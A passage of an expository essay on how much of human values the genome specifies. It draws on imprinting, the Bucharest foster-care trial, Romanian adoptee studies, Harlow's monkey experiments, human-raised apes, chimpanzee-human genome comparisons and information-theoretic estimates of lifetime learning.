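One reading of these cases is that the genome supplies only rewards, crude detectors and a way of learning, and that nearly all of what people value comes from experience. Turner holds a view of this kind. He accepts that imprinting is real, but says it involves things an animal can see directly, so it doesn't show that the genome can locate an abstract idea, such as cheating, in the brain.

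Others conclude that the genome specifies a great deal. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the debate on innate ideas*, argue that motives and concepts must have evolved together. An animal can't learn what to want from its surroundings, so evolution has to supply its motives, and a motive needs some way of identifying its object. An urge to avoid mating with siblings is useless to an animal that can't tell who its siblings are. Turner starts instead from the claim that people learn their concepts, and concludes that the genome can't attach motives to them. Byrnes's mechanism allows a position between these two, because a crude innate test for a sibling or a spider can be enough to find the full concept later.

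Evolutionary psychologists since the 1980s have also argued that the genome leaves out whatever the world reliably provides. A child will always encounter solid objects that fall when dropped, so the genome doesn't need to encode gravity to build a brain that understands it. In a more recent version of the argument, the genome is like a program in a very high-level language, with the whole environment as its standard library. A programmer can sort a list exactly with one short command because the sorting code is already in the library.

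Pointing to something in the library takes little information, for the same reason that a bit or two can pick out a familiar photograph. Choosing one item from a million takes about 20 bits, whether the item is a single number or something as complex as a hen. But the item must already be in the library, and an organism that relies on the library will develop differently if someone changes it.

The library reading is most convincing for features that are the same for everyone. One of its defenders points out that lungs need air of a certain composition and pressure to develop properly, but nobody says that lungs learn their structure from the air. This is reasonable, because all babies breathe much the same air, and the air can't explain why lungs differ from gills. The comparison fails for a particular mother's appearance, because each hen looks slightly different and her chick's preference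 differs accordingly.

The library reading also fails for much of what parents teach, because the genome supplies a tendency to learn from parents, but the parents choose what to teach. Supporters of this reading imagine that parents reliably show their children pictures of bears. Every child then acquires the concept of a bear, and one could say that the DNA encodes it in compressed form. But if the same parents showed pictures of dragons, the same DNA would produce a concept of dragons.

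Both readings are consistent with the same number of bits in each of these cases. One commenter on Turner's essay suggested replacing the question of what is "directly specified" with two measurable ones: how much information it takes to describe a brain given its genome, and how much it takes given its environment. For the imprinted chick in the table, the answers are 80,000 bits and 1,000 bits. Some people stress the first figure and say that the genome specifies little, while others stress the second and say that a little is enough.

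Disagreement remains over how precisely evolution can adjust what people care about. Another commenter proposed looking for a genetic change that affects how people think about seeking power and has no other visible effect. Finding one would suggest that evolution can finely control a single learned concept, even if the mechanism is indirect. It would be hard to prove that the change had no other effect, because most genes that influence the brain have several functions.

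## What severe early deprivation removes

A chick that sees a red box instead of a hen becomes attached to the box, but many children in Romanian institutions had nobody who stayed long enough for them to form an attachment. These children had ordinary human genomes but lacked part of the environment in which those genomes normally work, so comparing them with other children can show what the missing part does. Raising apes in human homes is the reverse test, because the apes get a human home without having a human genome.

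### Expected experience

In 1987 William Greenough, James Black and Christopher Wallace distinguished two ways in which experience shapes the brain. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* explains that experience-expectant processes are set up for experiences common to all members of a species, while experience-dependent processes are unique to an individual. A caregiver's attention is an experience common to the species, but the caregiver's face, voice and favorite songs are specific to one child.

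The best-understood examples involve vision. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* describes how the brain produces too many synapses around birth and then prunes the excess. In rhesus monkeys, rapid production in the main visual area begins two months before the due date and ends 61 days after birth. The rate of production stays the same in monkeys born early, even though they see light sooner. The timing therefore doesn't seem to depend on light, but experience affects which connections survive. If one eye gets no visual stimulation, connections from the other eye take over more than their share of the cortex, and *Use it and/or lose it* notes that this is difficult to reverse.

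Researchers have extended the idea from light to care. Nobody has traced the synapses behind attachment in the same detail, so the evidence comes mainly from children and animals deprived of care.

### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. According to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew the other 136 children's identifiers from a hat to assign half to foster care and half to care as usual.

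Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited 56 families themselves. Social workers supported the foster parents, who were meant to commit themselves to the child as well as provide food and shelter. The project also followed 72 local children who had never lived in an institution.

The institutionalized children's attachment was already badly disturbed before the trial could have had much effect. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) found serious problems among them by every method it used. The quality of care a child received in the institution was related to how well the child's attachments had formed.

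The draw makes it unlikely that genes, or parents' reasons for abandoning a child, explain later differences between the two groups. But Romania moved many children out of institutions, and by age 18 all but 13 of those in care as usual had joined families. The main analyses keep every child in the group the draw assigned, so they compare joining a family early with joining one later or never. They probably understate the harm of never having a family.

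The table combines 7,088 scores from 130 children aged 30 months to 18 years. A child with reactive attachment disorder rarely seeks or accepts comfort when upset. A child with disinhibited social engagement disorder is indiscriminately friendly and may walk off with a stranger.

| Outcome | Foster care minus care as usual, in standard deviations | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of reactive attachment disorder | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
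| Indiscriminate friendliness | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| Inattention and hyperactivity | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Body size | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| One measure of brain electrical activity | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |

If symptoms followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.61 would mean the average foster child had fewer symptoms of reactive attachment disorder than about 73 percent of the children in care as usual. Kathryn Humphreys, one of the researchers, told MDedge that placement in a family reduced these symptoms to "pretty much nonexistent". Indiscriminate friendliness improved less, and *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* found that it declined more slowly. Both scores came from caregivers' reports, and foster parents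 may describe their children more generously than institution staff do.

Most benefits of foster care were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood. But foster care made almost no difference to aggression and rule-breaking at younger ages, and a moderate difference in adolescence. Its effect on reactive attachment disorder shrank with age but did not disappear.

### Reward at age 12

In *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* (2018), Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether deprivation had changed how the children responded to rewards. At about age 12, the children played a game in which cartoon piñatas appeared with zero, one, two or four stars. A child who pressed a key in time won one point per star toward a $10 prize. A child who responds to rewards should do better when there are four stars than when there are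 none.

Children in care as usual improved less than foster children when more stars were at stake. The reported test statistic corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, after adjusting for each child's performance with no stars. Foster children did not differ significantly from children who had always lived in families. The stars improved performance less in children who had spent more of their lives in institutions.

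The same children also pressed keys to match numbers on a screen, and the numbers sometimes followed a repeating sequence of ten. Foster children picked up the pattern better than children in care as usual, but not as well as the never-institutionalized children. Recovery was therefore more complete for some kinds of learning than for others.

Sheridan and colleagues suggest that infants normally learn from caregivers that their actions bring rewards, as when a baby cries and someone comes with milk or a hug. They also propose that a weaker response to rewards leads to depression, but the evidence for this is less convincing. Foster children and children in care as usual had similar levels of depressive symptoms at age 12, and both groups had more than the never-institutionalized children.

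### Age at placement and later life

The foster children joined their families at between 7 and 33 months of age. Those placed earlier did better on a combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity, but the standardized association between age at placement and this measure weakened from −0.23 at 42 months to −0.18 at age 8 and −0.09 at age 16, when it was indistinguishable from zero. Age at placement predicted psychiatric symptoms only in early childhood.

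A different measure gave a sharper contrast at age 12. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* reports that 56 percent of foster children were functioning well, compared with 23 percent in care as usual. Among the foster children, the figure was 79 percent for those placed before 20 months and 46 percent for those placed later. Children were assigned to foster care at random, but their age at placement was not random, so the comparison by age is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. All the foster children were also placed fairly young, so the trial can't show what would have happened to children who first joined a family at seven.

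By adolescence, staying with the same family mattered more than having joined it early. More than half of the foster children had left their original family by the last of these assessments, and those who had left had more symptoms and lower scores than those who had stayed. Moving may have harmed them, or families may have found it harder to keep children who already had more problems.

In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025) asked 16-year-olds to make up stories from prompts such as a failed math test. A story scored highly if someone noticed the main character's distress and helped. Teenagers who had lived in institutions scored 0.49 standard deviations below those who had not. Foster children scored 0.21 above those in care as usual, but the interval ran from −0.20 to 0.62, so there may have been no benefit.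 The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted the scores, but care before age five did not reliably predict them. The researchers rated care differently at the youngest ages, which may partly explain the difference. The result still suggests that what people expect from others can change well after infancy.

The differences continued into adulthood. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a follow-up when the participants were nearly 19. The foster children had the practical and social skills of a typical 15.2-year-old, compared with 12.5 for those in care as usual. Both groups were well behind the never-institutionalized group.

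### The Romanian adoptees

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted after Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, along with 52 children adopted within the UK. The Romanian children had spent up to 43 months in institutions with poor hygiene, too little food and hardly any individual care. *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains why the comparison is strong even without random assignment. The children entered institutions very early, and almost none left before the regime fell, so the length of a child's stay depended mostly on birth date rather than on how the child was developing.

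*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed the adoptees to ages 22 to 25. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were mostly similar to the UK adoptees. Canalization may help explain how they recovered. Risk rose steeply among children with six to twelve months of deprivation. The Bucharest trial can't test this threshold because no child in it joined a foster family before the age of six months.

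Among those with more than six months of deprivation, three kinds of problem persisted into adulthood despite many years in stable and supportive homes: autism-like symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and indiscriminate friendliness. For indiscriminate friendliness, the estimated odds of having more symptoms were about 12 times those of the UK adoptees, with an uncertainty range from about 2.5 times to nearly 60.

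Low IQ was far more common in the long-deprived group than among the UK adoptees at ages 6 and 11, but no more common by adulthood. Emotional problems were no more common in the long-deprived group at age 6, but were three to four times as common by adulthood. Of the 72 long-deprived people who took part as adults, 15 (21 percent) had no problem at any assessment, while 18 (25 percent) had at least one at every assessment.

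Children who stayed longer in the institutions were also older when they left, so the study can't separate the length of deprivation from its timing. Many children died there, and the survivors may have been unusually resilient, which would make the study understate the harm. Later help may matter too. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that adoptees who had received professional help in childhood tended to do better, whether their symptoms were mild or severe.

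### Harlow's monkeys

No ethical study could take healthy babies from good homes and isolate them, so the Bucharest researchers could randomize only which children left the institutions. Children in institutions lack many things at once, including touch, conversation, play and a familiar face. Experiments on animals can remove or replace one thing at a time.

In the 1950s, many researchers thought infants became attached to their mothers because mothers supplied food. The psychologist Harry Harlow separated rhesus monkeys from their mothers the day after birth and gave each one two artificial mothers, one made of wire mesh and one covered in terry cloth. Only the wire mother provided food, but *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* reports that the infants spent far more time with the cloth mother. A taste for soft contact therefore doesn't depend on learning that soft things bring milk,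 which is good evidence for an innate drive.

Harlow also raised monkeys in cages where they could not see, hear, smell or touch any other monkey. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* contrasts this with partial isolation, in which infants could see, hear and smell other monkeys but not touch them. Isolated infants remained socially isolated as adults. The experimenters fed the monkeys, so hunger can't explain this result, though it might for some of the Romanian adoptees.

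*A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes two monkeys raised with artificial mothers. One began life with a warm mother, became less affectionate and explored less when it got a cold one, then recovered once the warm one returned. The other began with a cold mother and never became as affectionate. This is very weak support for the idea that early warmth has a lasting effect, because it compares only two monkeys.

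Harlow's harshest experiments caused great suffering, and researchers today would almost certainly not get permission to repeat them. *Longitudinal effects of early psychosocial deprivation on macaque executive function* describes a recent study of 11 monkeys raised by their mothers and 10 raised with other young monkeys. The team took over the animals when an American research center closed and did not separate any from their mothers for the study.

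### Why Genie is weak evidence

Accounts of deprivation often cite Genie, a girl whom California authorities found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had confined her to a room for most of her life and punished her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary English grammar, and some writers have treated her case as proof that language requires early exposure.

Genie may have had a disability from birth, and nobody can now find out how she would have developed in another family. She endured her father's abuse, a poor diet and isolation at the same time. After her rescue she moved between several homes, and people in at least one of them mistreated her. Any of these could have limited her speech.

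A single adoptee's case can mislead even when the history is clear. Someone who met only one adoptee might conclude that infants can do without a family, if that person was one of the 15 long-deprived people without problems, or that recovery is impossible, if that person was one of the 18 with problems at every age.

### Few bits, large effects

An expected experience can be essential and yet add almost nothing to a description of a child. If 999 infants in 1,000 have a regular caregiver, a reader who knows this rate gains only log₂(1,000/999), or about 0.0014 bits, from learning that a particular child had one. Learning that the child had none gives about 10 bits, which is still very little information, even though the difference could affect the child's IQ, growth and relationships for decades.

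We therefore can't infer from the size of the damage how much information the missing input contained. The same is true of genes. Changing one letter of DNA can kill an embryo, but that letter holds only two bits, far too few to describe a body. Conversely, a year of television static contains an enormous number of bits but would teach a child nothing.

A family also supplies a great deal of specific information, such as a language, family stories and the habits of particular people, and the children in institutions missed much of it. But children placed with 56 different foster families benefited on average, and those families presumably differed in their stories and habits. At least part of the benefit probably came from what good families have in common, which may take far fewer bits to describe than any one family's life.

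The tests were also poor at detecting the specific part of the children's values. Two foster children could have the same IQ and lack of symptoms but love different people and follow different religions. Most of the bits in a description of their values could differ without changing any score in the table.

### Lost motivation, lost skill and general harm

A child who doesn't run to an adult after a fall may not want comfort, may not know how to get it, or may be too ill or developmentally delayed to seek it. The distinction matters for an account of values because only the first is a change in what the child wants.

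Deprivation harmed the children in general ways. They were smaller and had lower IQs, and many of the adoptees had gone hungry. But general harm alone doesn't easily explain why the adoptees' IQs recovered while their social problems persisted, or why foster care in Bucharest improved attachment much more than it reduced hyperactivity.

The attachment results suggest the children had not permanently lost the ability to want a caregiver's comfort. Symptoms of reactive attachment disorder fell sharply once a child had a family, so the desire may have been dormant because nobody had responded to it. Indiscriminately friendly children approach people, which suggests they still want company but lack a strong preference for familiar people or a sense of social boundaries. The adoptees study can't show which of these they lack, because its three interview questions covered excessive friendliness,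 intrusiveness and unawareness of boundaries together.

The piñata game partly separates motivation from general harm. The researchers set its speed using each child's own reaction times and used the trials without stars as a baseline, so slow reactions alone shouldn't explain the result. But a child might fail to improve either because the points weren't appealing or because the child hadn't learned what the stars meant, and Sheridan and colleagues acknowledge that the game doesn't separate the two. Similarly, a low score on the storytelling test could reflect either a bleak view of other people or difficulty telling a story.

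Harlow tested motivation more directly by letting infant monkeys choose between two artificial mothers. Both were within reach, so the time an infant spent on each measured what it wanted.

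## What apes raised by humans do and do not acquire

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took a baby chimpanzee named Gua into their home and raised her with their son Donald, who was two and a half months older. Raising an animal with another species is known as cross-fostering. Gua had a chimpanzee's genome but much of a human child's environment, including constant care, household routines and people who talked to her. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) starts from stories of children who grew up among wolves. Leaving a baby in the jungle to see what happened would be outrageous, so the Kelloggs raised an ape among humans instead.

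If a human home were enough to produce human motives, an ape that grew up in one should acquire them.

| Ape | Human family or project | Time there | Later life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gua, chimpanzee | Winthrop and Luella Kellogg | Nine months in 1931–32, from the age of 7½ months | Went back to an ape colony and died of pneumonia at three |
| Viki, chimpanzee | Keith and Catherine Hayes | 1947 to 1954, from soon after birth | Died while still living with them |
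| Washoe, chimpanzee | Allen and Beatrix Gardner | 1966 to 1970, from infancy | Lived with other chimpanzees at research institutes until 2007 |
| Lucy, chimpanzee | Maurice and Jane Temerlin | More than ten years from 1964, from soon after birth | Moved to the Gambia and died in 1987 |
| Nim, chimpanzee | Herbert Terrace's project, in several homes | 1973 to 1977, from soon after birth | Moved between research centres and ended up in a sanctuary |
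| Kanzi, bonobo | Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's research group | From early childhood, alongside a bonobo mother | Lived with bonobos and researchers until 2025 |

Most of the projects after Gua's tried to teach apes language, and the dispute over the results has overshadowed their other findings. Viki learned to say about four words, while Washoe and Lucy each learned more than 100 signs. Terrace concluded that Nim mostly repeated signs his teachers had just made. Kanzi could follow some requests that depend on word order. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, a reanalysis of his performance, includes trials in which he correctly poured Coke into lemonade and lemonade into Coke. But whether an ape understands grammar doesn't establish whether it has any human motives, since it could have either without the other.

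### Attachment and mates

Gua became intensely attached to Winthrop Kellogg. For the first month she would hardly let go of his trouser leg, and when he went out she dragged his old coveralls around the house. Later, if he pretended to threaten Luella, Gua joined in the attack. Donald showed no clear preference for one person until he was about 16½ months old, and he made much less fuss when his mother left.

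A chimpanzee can evidently come to love a human without having a human genome. But infant chimpanzees normally cling to their mothers, so the home may only have directed an existing drive toward a new object, as the red box does for a chick. The strength of Gua's attachment is also hard to interpret because the researchers had just taken her from her mother, and Kellogg and Kellogg suspect that the shock explains much of her early behavior.

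The Kelloggs also thought Gua had learned from people to kiss for forgiveness. Primatologists have since seen chimpanzees kiss each other after fights, so this may have been ordinary chimpanzee behavior. Without a comparison group of chimpanzees that grew up with their own kind, researchers can easily overestimate the effect of a human home.

Lucy's story suggests that upbringing can affect whom an ape finds attractive. As she matured, she took a sexual interest in men and in photographs of them in *Playgirl*. Temerlin wrote that she approached other men but avoided close contact with him when she was fertile. This resembles the aversion Westermarck described between people who grow up together. If Temerlin's account is right, her upbringing influenced which species attracted her, but she still developed an aversion to the man who raised her. His account covers only one animal, though, and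 he was both her adoptive father and the main observer.

An ape raised by people can still bond with its own species. Washoe, for example, later adopted an infant chimpanzee, Loulis, who learned some signs from her.

### Rules without a conscience

Gua obeyed spoken commands more readily than Donald did, but each time only briefly. If someone told her to stop biting the wall, she stopped at once but often started again a moment later, and this could happen repeatedly within five minutes. Donald was harder to stop, but once he had stopped, he usually left the forbidden thing alone for a while.

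Gua also learned to hide what she was doing. At 11 months she took a block she wasn't allowed to chew, carried it behind a piece of furniture, then bent down to check whether anyone was watching. She understood which acts would annoy people, but this isn't the same as caring about a rule. Kellogg and Kellogg thought she changed her behavior only to satisfy her superiors.

The Kelloggs never saw either Donald or Gua stop a forbidden act because of a developing conscience. Unless someone had just told them to stop, they held back only when they noticed an adult watching. These observations therefore don't show that Donald had a moral sense and Gua didn't. Donald was about 19 months old when the experiment ended, and children typically don't protest when others break the rules of a game until they are two or three, so it ended too early to show whether Gua would have fallen behind.

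### Copying for its own sake

Donald, the child, copied Gua, the ape, a good deal. He tried to scrape the wall with his teeth, carried small objects in his mouth and imitated the bark Gua made when she saw food. Kellogg and Kellogg judged Gua to be the weaker imitator, and listed this among the differences that probably didn't depend on her human surroundings.

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared chimpanzees with three- and four-year-old children in a controlled experiment. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, which did nothing useful, and then used the stick to get a reward out. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees copied the useless steps about as often as children did. When it was transparent and they could see which steps mattered, the chimpanzees tended to skip the useless ones. The children kept copying them, a habit psychologists call over-imitation.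 *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies also did not find it in other primates, including bonobos and orangutans.

People still over-imitate as adults. *Social Learning in the Real-World* studied children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment. Of 100 people who watched a demonstration, 84 performed at least some of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 who hadn't seen one. The rate didn't differ significantly with age, and *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites studies in which adults copied such steps more faithfully than preschool children.

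Psychologists disagree about why children over-imitate. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes one explanation, that children wrongly believe the useless steps are necessary. If so, over-imitation is better evidence of what they believe than of what they want. Another explanation is that children copy to get along with people. The dual-process study gives some support to both. Children copied kind and unkind models equally at first, but once they knew there was more than one way to do the task, they preferred the kind model's way.

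Whatever the motive, copying everything lets a child pick up customs, such as clinking glasses before a drink, and learn their meaning later, if they have one. A learner that copies only the steps that visibly work will miss many of these customs.

These experiments don't test the effects of being raised as a member of a human family, because the chimpanzees had not been. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, make the same criticism of a well-known comparison in which 2½-year-old children did better than apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. The comparison didn't control for the children having grown up with people who talked to them and taught them. Human-reared apes do tend to imitate better than other apes, but *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* finds no evidence so far that any ape copies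 steps it can see are useless.

### Whether a home upgrades an ape

Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, two psychologists who study apes, once thought that being raised by humans might give apes a new understanding of other minds. They revised this view in 2004. In *Can the chimpanzee mind be upgraded?* (2006), Call explains that chimpanzees not raised by humans had started to pass the relevant tests.

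In earlier tests, chimpanzees had to find food using a helpful person's hints, a kind of cooperation they rarely practise. They did badly, perhaps because chimpanzees don't tell one another about food that one animal can keep for itself. When researchers made them compete for food instead, they took account of what a rival could and couldn't see, so they had this ability even when they failed the earlier tests.

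In one task, an animal has to point to the smaller of two piles of food to receive the larger. Chimpanzees at first seemed able to do this only when numerals replaced the food, but later experiments found that apes could learn it with real food. Call therefore doubts that symbols such as numerals created the ability, though they may help an ape to show it.

He suggests that human-reared apes may do better because they are less afraid of people and watch them more closely. Dogs do well on some of the same tasks, and few researchers would conclude that living with people has given dogs a human understanding of minds. But a change in what an ape attends to, and perhaps in what it finds rewarding, matters for the study of values even if the ape's reasoning is the same as before.

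### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* describes recent experiments with Kanzi, who communicated by pointing to symbols on a board. A researcher pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to pour the juice from one cup back into the jug. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the correct cup 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. He got no reward for correct answers in these trials. With an imaginary grape, he was right 68.9 percent of the time.

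Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether Kanzi believed that the cups of pretend juice held real juice. When they let him choose between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, he chose the real juice 77.8 percent of the time. They conclude that an ape can keep track of pretend objects, at least if it has had an upbringing like Kanzi's.

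In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests that Kanzi may instead have worked by elimination. If Kanzi had learned to point to cups with something in them, he might have avoided the cup he had just seen someone tip out, without understanding that anyone was pretending. His choice between real and pretend juice doesn't rule this out.

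The experiments also provide more evidence of what Kanzi could do than of what he wanted. Two-year-old children start pretend games themselves, whereas Kanzi followed games that people had set up. He may have enjoyed pretending, though. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend?* recounts that he once chose the symbols for "chase" and "tickle", then watched with apparent delight as two researchers pretended to chase and tickle each other. Viki may have started a pretend game herself. At 18 months, according to *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?*, she pulled an imaginary toy by an imaginary string and acted as if it had caught on the furniture. That report comes from Catherine Hayes, who was raising her.

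Kanzi was also unusual among bonobos. In *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, he learned to point to the person shown in a photograph. The researchers started to train four other bonobos at the same institution. Two never began pointing at people they could see, and the other two made little progress at choosing the right person before the research trip ended. They might have learned with more time, but Kanzi's results can't be taken as typical.

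### A home that was never quite human

None of these apes had a fully human upbringing. Gua spent her first seven months with her mother. Kanzi had a bonobo mother, Matata, and *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki* describes him as growing up with other bonobos and having frequent contact with people. Even devoted foster parents probably treat a human baby differently from a strong, hairy infant that bites. People also react to what an infant does, so a child who babbles and points will get more conversation than an ape that does neither.

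Many of the apes also lost their families. Nim had dozens of teachers in under four years, and Lucy had to leave the only home she knew. Time's *Babe & Ape* reported that Gua went back to learn "the prison life" of other captive chimpanzees. Such losses could harm an ape's social development as they harm a child's, so an ape's failure to acquire a human motive doesn't prove the genome was responsible.

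Successes are easier to interpret than failures, because even one ape that acquires a trait shows that the trait doesn't require a human genome, provided the observers are right about what they saw. But most of what we know about these apes' affections comes from a few people who loved them and had no way to record their behavior without bias.

### How much DNA separates the species

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that humans and chimpanzees split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reports about 35 million single-letter differences between the two genomes and 5 million insertions or deletions. The single-letter differences affect 1.23 percent of the DNA that the consortium could line up, and 14 to 22 percent of them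 are variation within a species rather than fixed differences between the two. Insertions and deletions are fewer but longer. *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* (Varki and Altheide) puts them at about 90 million bases, which brings the total difference to about 4 percent.

In comparisons between species, the complete ape genomes gave much larger figures, and 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape's genome had no simple one-to-one match. Much of the unmatched DNA is repetitive and changes quickly, and some is just hard for software to align, so these figures don't mean that over a quarter of our working DNA differs from a chimpanzee's. But the regions that vary in structure also include genes, and Yoo and colleagues identify several human-specific ones that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

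Most of the 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA arose by chance and have little or no effect. NHGRI, the US genome institute, estimates in *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005) that up to 3 million of them may be in genes or other functional DNA.

The human genome can be reconstructed from the chimpanzee genome and a list of the differences between them. The table gives rough sizes for parts of that list, using the same method as for the differences between a person's two copies of the genome. In the second row, every functional difference is counted as a change to one letter, and the last row is based on an average across ape lineages.

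| What the list includes | Number | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| All single-letter differences | 35 million | 42 megabytes |
| Differences in functional DNA | up to 3 million | 5 megabytes |
| Regions that differ in structure | 327 million bases | at most 82 megabytes |

The full list of functional differences sets an upper limit on how much information our genes can add to a chimpanzee's social motives, assuming the surroundings and chance events are already known. The amount could be far smaller, because many of the differences presumably affect the skin, the gut or the immune system. Nobody has measured what share affects social motives, but if it were one in a hundred of the 3 million, listing those differences would take about 74 kilobytes.

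The list also doesn't measure the size of human social motivation as a whole. Gua was attached to her caregivers and afraid of being alone, and Washoe cared for an infant. Humans need DNA for such motives too, but a list of differences omits any DNA that humans and chimpanzees share. The cross between burrowing mice had the same limitation.

Even a few genetic changes can have large consequences. For example, changes that made children more eager to copy other people could lead them to pick up a language, table manners and a religion.

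## How much a person learns in a lifetime

Researchers' estimates of how much a person learns range from about 1.5 megabytes for a language to several hundred megabytes for everything a person could take in by paying attention. These estimates are all rough, and none was meant to measure values.

### What people remember

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated the size of human memory from memory tests rather than a count of brain cells. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would raise the score. People who had never seen the material often took the same test, which showed what score guessing alone would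 produce. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent memorising, and got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

Turning a test score into bits requires an assumption about how memory works. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) describe a calculation in which Landauer assumed that the brain stores each picture as a random code. Suppose someone has studied 1,000 pictures. If the codes are 10 bits long, there are only 1,024 of them, so a new picture's code would match a studied one about 62 percent of the time, and the picture would wrongly seem familiar. With 14-bit codes, this would happen about 6 percent of the time. The number of mistakes therefore indicates the length of the codes, which Landauer put at 10 to 14 bits per item. Later experiments gave 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 for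 young children.

At two bits per second for 16 waking hours a day, a person would remember about 95 megabytes by the age of 18 and 370 megabytes by the age of 70. Landauer's various methods gave estimates of the same order of magnitude, about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

The weak point is the extrapolation from short experiments to a lifetime. People in a memory experiment are trying to learn, and nobody does that for 16 hours a day. They are also tested within days, which doesn't show how much they will remember after 30 years. Both problems could make the total too high. It could also be too low, because some kinds of learning were left out. Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and a test of memory for pictures doesn't detect learned feelings, such as a dislike of a neighbour. Lawrence Hunter published a critique in 1988. Landauer replied the same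 year, emphasising in his paper's title that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying cognitive capacities.

### The bits in a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated one large body of knowledge piece by piece. They measure what a learner gains as the fall in uncertainty,

ΔH = H(*R*) − H(*R* | *D*),

where *R* is some fact about the language, *D* is what the learner has heard, and H is uncertainty in bits. If a word could have any of 1,024 equally likely meanings and experience rules out all but one, the learner has gained ten bits.

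| Part of the language | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 at one bit on each of 300 dimensions | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 at 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Grammar | The correct structure of 111 varied sentences | 697 |

To learn a language, a person takes in about 12.5 million bits (1.6 megabytes) of information, or roughly 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Nearly all of it is word meanings. Grammar, which linguists have argued about most, takes fewer bits than the meanings of three words.

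The figure for word frequency comes from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6 percent of the time, about what one would expect if they remembered only four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

The figure for meanings is much less certain, because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of. Mollica and Piantadosi therefore give a range of 0.8 to 40.8 million bits for the whole language. For the low end, they suppose that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match each word to its concept. There are 40,000! possible pairings, so picking the right one takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 554,000. That is less than a twentieth of the 12 million in the table. The adult knows the same words in either case, but a child born with the concepts has far less to learn.

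### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures how fast people act and perceive rather than how much they remember. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Typing slows sharply if the letters are random.

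Other tasks give similar results. In one competition, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder took in one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards managed 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes managed 5. Zheng and Meister also list higher figures, including 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so ten bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

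The measure counts only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

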